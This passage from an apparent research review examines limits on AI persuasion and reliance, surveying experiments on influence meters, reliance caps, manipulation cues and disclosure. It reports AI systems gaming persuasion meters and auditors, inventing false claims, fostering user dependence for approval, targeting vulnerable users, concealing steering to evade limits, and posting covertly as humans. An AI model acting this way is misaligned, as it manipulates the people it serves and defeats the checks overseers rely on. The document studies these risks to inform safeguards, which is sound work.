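Rival campaigns can use the same models to argue opposite sides, so their influence can cancel out. If two campaigns each win over 340 people from the other, the net change is zero even though 680 people changed their minds. Canceling out requires both sides to reach similar numbers of voters, but experts told Javaid that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats.

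An opponent can also attack the chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's persuasiveness 0.31 SD lower after the stronger of two treatments. They also became less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. But opponents may not know that a popular assistant is biased, and they can't join its private conversations.

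Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the net effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. If a voter would otherwise have met a canvasser who moved her 3 points in the same direction, a chatbot that moves her 5 points adds only 2.

People who change their minds may then persuade others. Zu mentions the "two-step flow" theory, in which the media reach the public partly through opinion leaders. If each persuaded person persuades r others on average, and those people do the same, the total is multiplied by 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. With r at 0.2, the texting campaign's 340 becomes 425, and with r at 0.5 it becomes 680. The experiments described so far follow only their own participants, so they don't measure r.

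Elections have thresholds, so the same number of changed votes can have different consequences. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If 340 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, the margin would have moved by 680 and Gore would have won. The same 340 switches would not change the result of a race decided by 50,000 votes.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll in which 15 per cent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and calls this share potentially decisive. If chatbots had a 5-point effect on these voters and 40 per cent of it lasted, they would change 0.3 per cent of votes. That could reverse a two-candidate race decided by less than 0.6 points if the chatbots all favoured the loser. Races that close are rarer than talk of decisive voters can suggest.

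### A limit per user and a limit on the total

A limit on the average effect per user doesn't limit the total. Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to change the votes of no more than 5 in every 1,000 users. With 10,000 users, it could change up to 50 votes, and with 62 million, up to 310,000. The company could follow the rule while its influence on elections grew as it gained users.

A limit on the total solves that problem but lets a company concentrate its influence. If a chatbot may change 1,000 votes of any kind, it could change the votes of 51 of the 100 US senators on a bill and use about 5 per cent of its limit. For an assistant with 62 million users, the same limit allows one changed vote per 62,000 users.

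A two-level limit would combine them:

|δg| ≤ b for every group g

|n1w1δ1 + n2w2δ2 + …| ≤ B

where

- δg is the average effect on users in group g, positive in one direction and negative in the other,
- ng is the number of users in that group,
- wg is the weight given to each of their decisions,
- b is the limit per user and B is the limit on the total.

A regulator that looked only at the sum would miss a chatbot that pushes a million left-wing users further left and a million right-wing users further right by the same amount, because the two effects cancel. With the limit for each group, the regulator would detect a large enough push, but only if it had separated those groups beforehand.

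The weights are meant to stop a company from concentrating its influence on powerful people. If a senator's vote counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary voter's, changing one senator's vote would use ten times a total budget of 1,000 ordinary votes. A regulator could partly base the weights on how close a vote is likely to be, but would still have to decide how a senator's vote compares with a judge's ruling or a minister's signature. The company would also need to know which users hold such positions, and many of them would rather not reveal it.

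To calculate the total, a regulator would have to add up influence across every product that uses the same model, without double-counting people who use more than one. It would also need to include the people whom users then persuade. An experiment could estimate this by changing the chatbot's behaviour in some randomly chosen towns and surveying everyone there, including people who never use it.

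Even good experiments would give only a rough estimate of a large product's total effect. With a million users in each group, the margin of error for a yes-or-no decision is about 0.14 percentage points, which across 62 million users is about 86,000 people in either direction. If people's earlier answers explained 80 per cent of the variation, adjusting for them would reduce the margin to about 38,000 people, still far more than a budget of 1,000.

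An experiment on senators would be imprecise because there are only 100 of them. Splitting them into two groups would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the experiment could miss an effect large enough to decide most close votes. A regulator would have to either assume that senators respond like other people or forbid the chatbot from trying to persuade them.

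## Whether a cap could be enforced, and what it would guarantee

Randomised experiments can estimate a chatbot's influence on a group, but usually only after the conversations are over. To stop a chatbot when it reaches a cap, a company would need a running estimate of its influence in each conversation. Two research teams have recently tested software that could provide such estimates.

### Meters for live conversations

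Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether language models can predict from a conversation how far it changed someone's mind. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful. Each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Four language models then predicted the second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

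The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points. But people's ratings moved by only 15.7 points on average, up or down, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, and GPT-4o's was only 9 per cent smaller. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as predicting no change, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse.

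This comparison is a little harsh, because many people hardly moved, which makes zero a hard guess to beat. The correlations show that the models' estimates partly tracked who had moved more. Some of the error comes from ordinary variation in how people use a slider, which no meter could predict. Still, a budget has to track amounts, and an error of 14 points is too large to determine whether a particular user has reached a ten-point cap.

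Averaging over many users reduces random errors but not biases. Llama overestimated the change by 2.8 points per conversation, while GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3. Over twenty conversations, Llama's bias would overstate the total change by 56 points. A company could correct for a known bias, but it would have to check the correction against real ratings each time it updated the chatbot. Giving the models each person's age, personality and values didn't consistently improve their estimates.

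Even a perfect prediction of the second rating would not show how much the chat influenced the person, because it would include changes that would have happened without the chat.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a simulated person instead. They first collected 255 conversations in which people talked to GPT-5 and re-rated a claim after each of its messages. In one set of 84 conversations, about half the people barely changed their ratings. The others' ratings shifted a lot early and then moved part of the way back, so a rating taken only at the end would miss the early peak.

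Their simulation contains a small network of linked beliefs. If its confidence that short videos reduce attention spans rises, for example, so does its confidence that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into separate claims, the network updates its beliefs, and the language model writes a reply.

An AI judge gave the simulated conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary language model playing the same part. But a simulation that seems human may still fail to predict what a particular person will do. Moore and colleagues tested prediction on a single claim, about social media, using 76 people's conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the belief network, 0.145 for the ordinary language model, and 0.151 when other participants with similar starting beliefs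 were used as the prediction. The researchers call this a pilot signal, and the gap between the two simulations is too small to support a stronger claim.

The belief network had a clearer advantage when a persuader offered no arguments and just repeated that the claim was true or false. Repetition moved the network less than GPT-5's arguments did, as one would hope, but it moved the ordinary language models more. In one case, repetition moved a simulated person's view on internet censorship by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. A company that used such a simulation to measure influence would rate simple repetition as more influential than GPT-5's arguments.

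### Training against a meter

A measure of persuasion can also become less accurate once developers train a system on it. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to persuade a simulated listener. After each turn, they asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They rewarded the persuader for raising the probability of "yes" and for getting the listener to accept the proposal.

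When the researchers gave the listener's reported openness a moderate weight in the persuader's reward, the listener fully accepted in 52.5 per cent of test conversations, compared with 35.8 per cent when they rewarded only the outcome and the overall quality of the conversation. When they doubled the weight, reported openness ended just as high, but acceptance fell to 30 per cent. The persuader had learned to make the listener report openness without agreeing. A regulator looking only at reported openness would have thought the two persuaders equally influential.

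Training a system to change a listener's belief can also change how it persuades. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court, with a larger model as the juror. They rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising the juror's stated probability of guilt. When the juror started at 10 per cent, training increased the smallest model's average effect from a rise of 49 percentage points to one of 86. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six, although nobody had told the prosecutor to invent anything.

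Wei and colleagues then subtracted points whenever an AI auditor detected one of eleven bad strategies, such as threats or false information. This cut their number by more than half, but it reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts. Training also became less effective, raising the smallest model's persuasive effect by only 27 per cent. Because the same auditor supplied the penalties and measured the improvement, some of the apparent progress may have come from prosecutors learning what the auditor missed.

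These experiments mostly rewarded systems for high readings, but a company enforcing a cap would want low ones. None of the experiments tested whether a system rewarded for low readings would learn to persuade in ways the meter doesn't detect. Such a system would still have the same incentive to exploit any gap between the reading and the real effect.

Occasional checks against the truth may help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to solve reasoning problems using scores from an AI evaluator. Eventually the model's accuracy collapsed while its score kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 or 10 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse. A company could similarly survey a random 1 per cent of its users. But unlike the answer to a reasoning problem, the true effect of a chat on one user can never be observed, so the surveys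 could correct the meter only for groups.

### A model of growing reliance

Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* looks at reliance, the fraction of a person's decisions that follow the AI's advice instead of the person's own plan, so it doesn't need to measure beliefs. A driver might start by checking an app's directions against her own idea of the route. The app is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. Her reliance has risen from near zero to near one, though her destination hasn't changed.

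Oberman describes this growth with the equation

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

where

- ε(t) is reliance in round t, from 0 to 1,
- η is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance,
- δ is how quickly reliance fades.

Suppose the driver's reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade, and each message has an η of 0.1. Her reliance is 10 per cent after one message, 19 per cent after two and 27 per cent after three. Each increase is smaller than the last because she has less independence left to lose. If reliance also fades with a δ of 0.05, it levels off at η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

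An AI trained to win approval may have a reason to make people rely on it. In the model, a flattering or dependence-building message is slightly less useful than the best answer, so it gets a little less approval now. But people who rely on the AI second-guess it less and approve of it more, so the message brings extra approval in every later round. Whether the later gains outweigh the initial loss depends on γ, the weight the AI gives to the next round compared with the present one.

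In one of the paper's examples, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 and has an η of 0.1, and each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round. The first message is worth sending if γ is above 0.5. When γ is 0.45, the AI always gives the best answer. At 0.55, it sends two reliance-building messages, which bring reliance to 19 per cent, and then stops. At 0.9 it continues until reliance is at least 89 per cent, and at 0.99 until it is about 99 per cent. The approval weights are the same in every case, so a developer who tested the AI in short sessions could see only good answers and then release it to people who will interact with it for years.

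Some evidence supports the link between reliance and approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This fits the assumption but doesn't prove it, since people who want to be told what to do may both rely on an AI more and rate it higher.

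### Why a check at launch guarantees nothing

Oberman proves that two checks a company might apply to its assistant, even together, put no useful limit on the eventual loss. The first is a test before release. If users follow the assistant's advice in only 1 per cent of decisions, the company might conclude that it can't do much harm. The second is a rule that no single message may change a user's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance.

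No message can ever break the rule on messages. If a driver follows the app on 20 per cent of her trips, a message can change what she does on at most 20 per cent of them, because she ignores the app on the rest. As she relies on the app more, the limit rises too, so every message still passes.

A stricter limit on how far each message can steer her wouldn't solve this, because the app can recommend the route she was already going to take and compliment her sense of direction. That message doesn't change her route, but it can make her more likely to follow the next one.

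The launch test fails for a similar reason. It measures ε at the start, and the conversations then change it. For any starting level below full reliance, and any loss short of the maximum, Oberman's model has a value of γ at which the AI eventually causes a greater loss. The starting level alone therefore can't distinguish the assistants that will cause such a loss from those that won't.

A launch test that measured the growth of reliance would be more useful. If no message had an η above 0.001, a user whose reliance started at zero could reach at most 9.5 per cent after 100 messages. The company would need long trials with real users to establish that limit on η, and the result would hold only for the version it tested and for a limited number of messages.

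### What an enforced cap guarantees

An enforced cap keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. To see what that guarantees, suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, judged by her original goals, and each later round counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.95 and every future round is worth 1, the total is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, so she can lose at most 20.

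If ε is the cap, Oberman proves that

future loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ)²

The formula includes the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because following a single piece of bad advice could ruin every later round, and once because she has a chance to follow bad advice in every round. At γ = 0.95, the formula multiplies the cap by 400, so a cap of 0.01 limits the loss to 4. A cap of 0.05 limits it to 20, but she could not lose more than that even without a cap.

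The formula somewhat overestimates the loss, because it counts the loss of the same future gains more than once. In the worst case, the user does as well as she would have alone until she first follows the advice, and gets nothing afterwards. The last column of the table gives her expected loss in that case.

| Cap on reliance | Limit from the formula | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 3.4 |
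| 0.05 | 20 (no guarantee) | 10.3 |
| 0.20 | 80 (no guarantee) | 16.7 |

A cap of 0.05 therefore protects her, though she could still lose half of everything. The protection is weaker for people who care more about the distant future. With γ at 0.99, a perfect future is worth 100, and even a cap of 0.01 allows a worst-case loss of about 50.

A cap doesn't undo past changes. If a user has taken an AI's advice to leave her job, capping her reliance afterwards limits the harm further advice can do, but it doesn't get her job back. Small risks also add up under a cap. If she has a 1 per cent chance of following the AI in each round, and following it once does permanent damage, her chance of having escaped it is 37 per cent after 100 rounds and 5 per cent after 300. The formula still holds only because it gives very little weight to rounds that far in the future.

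The theorem assumes that the cap holds but provides no way to enforce it. Slowing the AI to a human pace would limit its messages but not the user's response to them. An organisation has better options. A bank could have its staff record a decision before they see the AI's advice, and count how often they switch. It could also withhold the advice in 99 randomly chosen cases out of 100, which would keep reliance at or below 1 per cent however persuasive the AI became. Neither method suits someone who uses an assistant at home and can ask it about anything.

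### Sessions of 15 and 16 rounds

Another safeguard is to reset the relationship regularly, so that the AI never benefits from the reliance it builds. In the paper's main example of this, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1, η is 0.01 and γ is 0.95. Reliance starts at zero, doesn't fade during a session, and returns to zero at each reset.

A message sent in the first round raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to approval in each later round of the session. In a 15-round session, the gains over the 14 later rounds total 0.097 after discounting, slightly less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message. In a 16-round session, they total 0.102. Building reliance therefore doesn't produce a net gain in any round of a 15-round session, but it does in the first round of a 16-round session.

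Behaviour changes abruptly at 16 rounds, but the harm at that point is tiny. The same calculation for longer sessions shows how the harm grows.

| Rounds between resets | Reliance-building messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 4 | 4% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No resets | 64 | 47% |

A company that allowed 20 rounds instead of 15 would therefore do little damage in this example. A mistake about η would matter more. If each message built reliance twice as fast, the longest safe session would fall from 15 rounds to 6. But if reliance faded by 5 per cent every round, building it wouldn't be worthwhile even without resets. Oberman chose the numbers as an illustration, so 15 rounds is not a recommendation for real products.

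A reset also removes only the incentive to build reliance. An AI that does so for another reason, such as an advertiser's instructions, can still build a lot of reliance within one session. With an η of 0.1, reliance could reach 77 per cent by the last of 15 rounds.

Resetting reliance is also difficult in practice, because clearing the chatbot's memory doesn't remove the user's habit of relying on it. She may start the next session as trusting as she was at the end of the last. A real reset might require a break from the assistant, possibly a long one. If reliance fades by 5 per cent of its current level each day, it takes about two months to fall from 24 per cent to 1 per cent.

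The table compares the three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Limits future loss | Removes the incentive to build reliance | Undoes past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at launch | No | No | No |
| Enforced cap | Yes, if low enough | Not if the cap leaves room for growth | No |
| Regular resets | Not in general | Yes, if sessions are short enough | No |

Developers could also change the reward. In the model, an AI that gains nothing from a user's reliance never builds it, however long the relationship lasts. Training on something other than users' approval might achieve what resets do without erasing the assistant's memory. This would work only if the new reward didn't also rise with reliance, and a reward based on sales or time spent in the app probably would.

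### What the model leaves out

The model uses one number for all of a person's reliance, which can hide heavy reliance on one subject. Someone who follows an AI's advice in only 10 of her 1,000 decisions in a year has an overall reliance of 1 per cent, even if those ten are all her decisions about her marriage. Real use does vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but much higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

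Average reliance could also stay under a cap while a few vulnerable users relied heavily on the AI. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, models learned to target 2 per cent of simulated users. If those users followed the AI 40 per cent of the time and everyone else followed it 0.2 per cent of the time, the average would still be just under 1 per cent.

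Oberman's model also keeps the person's goals fixed, so it can describe a driver who gives up control of her route, but not Bob, who comes to want the conspiracy theories a system shows him. Kanwal and Tran's budget is meant for changes like Bob's, and a cap on reliance can't replace it.

The most important assumption here is that a person either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway, and never uses the advice to form a new plan of her own. But a driver whose app tells her to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that the limit on losses still holds for someone who can use the messages this way, because more information can't reduce what her best plan would achieve.

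But people don't always reason well from what they read. Suppose a chatbot gives the resident a misleading account of the road charge. She thinks it over, changes her mind and votes against the charge, though the chatbot never told her how to vote. Under the model, this isn't reliance, because she followed her own plan. Yet the chatbot changed that plan, and most experiments on persuasion measure changes of this kind. So a cap on reliance would limit obedience but leave much persuasion unrestricted.

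People can also lose skills they no longer use. If the driver has forgotten how to find her way, resetting her reliance to zero won't make her as independent as she was before. Oberman notes that neither caps nor resets prevent this loss of skill.

Some of the simplifications make the model's results too pessimistic. In the model, users' reliance on the AI grows only in response to messages designed to build it, whatever the quality of the advice. Many people rely on a pharmacist or a navigation app because the advice has usually been right, and they would stop if it began to be wrong. If bad advice reduced reliance in the model, the AI would be less able to exploit that reliance, at least where users could tell that the advice was bad.

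### The help that caps and resets remove

Both safeguards block good advice along with bad. Suppose a user's decisions are worth 0.6 per round without help, and a good adviser would raise this to 0.8. With γ at 0.95, she would gain 4 in total by following the adviser every time, but only 0.04 with a cap of 0.01.

If a bad adviser's advice ruins everything the first time she follows it, always following it would lose her the full value of 12 that she could have had alone. Under the cap, she would lose about 2. The cap therefore removes 99 per cent of the possible benefit but only 83 per cent of the possible harm, because the harm in this example is permanent and the benefit isn't, so one mistake in many rounds is enough to do lasting damage. If the harm lasted only one round, the cap would reduce both by 99 per cent.

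The drawbacks of a reset depend on its form. If it clears the assistant's memory, a tutor that forgets which mistakes a pupil keeps making will teach less well, and a health assistant that forgets an allergy may be dangerous. A company could keep such facts and clear the rest, but users often trust an assistant partly because of the facts they have shared with it. If the reset is a break from use, it is hardest on people who need help every day.

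Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends partly on whether dependence is bad in itself. In one of the paper's examples, an AI always recommends what the user would have chosen anyway. She loses nothing, but Oberman still counts her guaranteed value as lower, because she couldn't resist if the advice changed. That worry is reasonable for a product that its owner can update overnight. But someone who has relied on a good doctor for twenty years is exposed in the same way, and few people would advise her to follow the doctor only one time in a hundred.

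Caps would do less damage if they varied with the decision. A low cap makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as selling a house or leaving a partner, because following advice even once can do lasting harm. Advice about recipes or routes hardly needs a cap, because the user can see the result and choose differently next time. The company would have to recognise which kind of decision a user was facing. An assistant that can't cap a user's reliance directly could still suggest that she wait a week or ask someone else before acting.

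## Whether measurable signs separate manipulation from persuasion

A company that limited only manipulation would need some sign of it, and any such sign could flag honest persuasion or miss manipulation. Experiments can show how often each error happens, because the researchers wrote the AI's instructions and know whether they told it to lie, apply pressure or hide its aim.

### Counting manipulative tactics

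In a study reported in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether an AI that uses more manipulative tactics changes more minds. Each of the 10,101 participants (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India) considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model not to deceive anyone or invent information when talking to one of these groups, and to use manipulative tactics with the other.

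An AI judge then searched the model's replies about public policy for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning another group, casting doubt on the person's own perception, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around them.

| Public policy | One-sided cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
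| Replies with at least one cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| People who agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| People who donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with a cue more than threefold, but the differences in outcome between the two chatbots are small enough to be due to chance.

In the conversations about investments and supplements, where nobody counted cues, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference on three of eight measures. The largest was in the supplement conversations, where 55 per cent of people who had preferred the other supplement switched, compared with 41 per cent without the instruction. Manipulative tactics can therefore work, but an auditor can't estimate how well they work by counting them.

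In the policy conversations, people moved less towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make such appeals look less effective than they are.

Counting cues can replace moral judgment only if different people identify the same cues. The AI judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Its overall accuracy in ordinary use should be higher than on the hard set, because many cases would be easy. The disagreement among people is a bigger problem. On a small sample of the hard replies, experts' agreement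 with the AI judge scored 0.15 and their agreement with members of the public scored −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A better judge would need to learn from answers that people agree on, and there don't seem to be any for the hard cases.

Manipulation may also work without recognisable tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People talked to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or one with both that kind of goal and a set of established psychological tactics. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, 12.8 per cent switched to a harmful option after talking to the neutral assistant, compared with 42.3 per cent with the hidden goal alone and 41.5 per cent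 with the tactics as well. At least three quarters of the people who talked to each manipulative assistant called it helpful.

The assistant given only a hidden goal may have used such tactics without being told to, so the experiment doesn't prove that the tactics are unnecessary. But an auditor could have found the hidden goal by reading the assistant's instructions, without counting tactics.

The error rate of a cue count depends on how manipulation is defined. In the policy conversations, more than 90 per cent of replies from the model with only a hidden goal contained no cue. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues argue, that model was manipulating people throughout, and the count missed nearly all of it. Someone who thinks an advocate may keep quiet about its aim, provided it doesn't deceive anyone, would say those replies were correctly classed as not manipulative.

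### Truth and the size of the effect

Lies are easier to define than pressure. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI debunked it, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor who saw only the sizes of these effects couldn't tell which chatbot was misleading people. Asking the participants wouldn't have helped either, because they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and thought the two AIs were about equally unbiased.

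Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of conversations where the AI was debunking a theory, compared with 7 per cent where it was promoting one. Part of the reason may be that participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Still, a regulator who flagged every change of that size would catch more than twice as many debunkings as promotions, and would miss 93 per cent of the promotions.

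The size of a chatbot's persuasive effect doesn't show whether the chatbot is telling the truth, although requiring it to be truthful does change the effect. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and the third used the same model with an instruction to make only accurate arguments.

| | Promoting the theory | Debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o: change in belief | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
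| Ordinary GPT-4o: false claims | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate: change in belief | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Told to be accurate: false claims | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction removed more than half of the promoting effect and left the debunking effect roughly unchanged. Some of the reduction came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the AI didn't promote the theory at all, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the ordinary model's.

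It did this largely with true statements, picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Researchers call this paltering, and the pension chatbot did it too.

The share of false claims is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a chatbot does. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
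|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, although chance could explain some of the differences between them.

Costello and colleagues' debriefing suggests that an auditor could also test a chatbot by correcting its false statements and measuring how much of its influence remains. After an AI had promoted a theory, the AI told participants in a second conversation that the first had misled them, and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points. When the AI had instead debunked a theory, corrections left the debunking's effect in place.

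The results of this test are hard to interpret because a correction also persuades. Participants ended 5.8 points below where they had started, so the second conversation did more than cancel the first. An auditor would have to separate the effect of removing a falsehood from the effect of arguing for the other side. The test is also little use against paltering, because there may be no false statement to correct.

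### What happens when people learn the aim

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. In earlier research, AI had been fairly persuasive on these policies.

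Support rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98 per cent knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The fuller notice did give people new information, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative after reading it. Because the notice described the aim, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't show which mattered. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose might put people off more than learning the purpose itself.

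The chatbot followed the same instructions in all three groups. The half of the effect that disappeared can be attributed to manipulation, and the rest to honest persuasion, only if the warnings did not change the effect of sound arguments.

The evidence suggests that measurable signs don't separate manipulation from persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people of the economists' view while staying truthful. Before the chat, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

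The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent, with a confidence interval from 16 to 40. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. Democrats and Republicans had received opposite warnings about the same model, so the reduction can't have depended on which way ChatGPT leaned. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote and argued more. This is weak evidence of careful scrutiny, which should have left more of the effect of a sound argument intact.

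Even a warning that isn't about a particular chatbot can reduce persuasion. The general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* cut it by 46 per cent. In one of the experiments, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. The drop after a warning may therefore measure how suspicious people have become rather than how much the chatbot was hiding. These experiments used AIs instructed to persuade, and the researchers leave open how the warning would affect people's response to accurate or helpful advice.

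One result, however, fits the view that measurable signs can separate manipulation from persuasion. Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI could debunk conspiracy theories for people who already believed one. Telling one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the debunking, but telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened it substantially. The effect of honest persuasion therefore survived disclosure and depended on the evidence.

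But only 132 people received the warning. The researchers had planned for groups of about 150, which would have given them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the effect. A reduction of 28 per cent, like the one in the economics experiment, could easily have gone unnoticed.

Disclosure can also fail to weaken influence that has nothing to do with a person's interests. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Readers chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time when an ordinary search page placed those books near the top, and 61.2 per cent of the time when a chatbot had instructions to push them.

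With a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the share of choices that went to sponsored books was still 55.5 per cent, a fall that could be due to chance. Luck alone would have produced a share of about 20 per cent, so roughly 86 per cent of the extra sales remained under full disclosure. The sponsored books were selected at random, so the chatbot wasn't promoting them on their merits. On Klenk's account, its influence would be manipulative because it promoted the books regardless of whether readers had a reason to prefer them.

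The readers didn't seem to mind the steering much. After choosing a book, they could swap it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot pushed sponsored books. A test of whether people object later would have missed most of this steering, unless the steering counts as harmless because the readers were happy to keep their books.

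The table brings these results together.

| What the AI was doing | What people learned | Change in its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a policy and hiding its aim | That it was an AI | None detected |
| Arguing for a policy and hiding its aim | Its aim and instructions | Halved |
| Arguing against people's political views | That AI can be told to persuade | Down 46% |
| Truthfully correcting economic beliefs | That it favoured the other party | Down 28% |
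| Debunking conspiracy theories | That it would try to change their minds | None detected |
| Pushing randomly chosen books | That it promoted some books, and which ones | None detected |

Some of the honest chatbots lost influence and some didn't, and the same was true of the chatbots with hidden or commercial aims.

A chatbot that hides its aim can look safer on other measures. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its steering, sponsored choices fell to 40.7 per cent, and only 14.6 per cent of readers noticed any bias. A limit of 50 per cent on sponsored choices would have blocked the chatbot that labelled its sponsored books but allowed the one that concealed its steering.

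### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers secretly tested AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. It is one of the few experiments to have tested covert AI on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Reddit later allowed the moderators to publish the comments. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of them.

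| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93.3% |
| Citing outside sources | 74.8% |
| Conceding or partly agreeing | 72.6% |
| Appealing to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to someone's identity, such as age or politics | 46.1% |
| Using a vivid case to suggest that something is common | 43.8% |
| Claiming an identity, such as a profession | 42.9% |

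People use most of these tactics in ordinary arguments. Conceding a point and citing a source are good habits, and anecdotes are common in online forums. Earlier research on this forum found that most human comments made no appeal to authority, which suggests the AI's style was unusual. But Jaidka and Ahmed didn't label human comments from the same discussions, so nobody knows how many honest users their method would flag.

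The appeals to personal experience are different, because a language model has no personal experiences of its own. But a real trauma counsellor and an AI posing as one could post the same sentence, so an auditor would need the operator's records, or proof of who was posting, to tell them apart.

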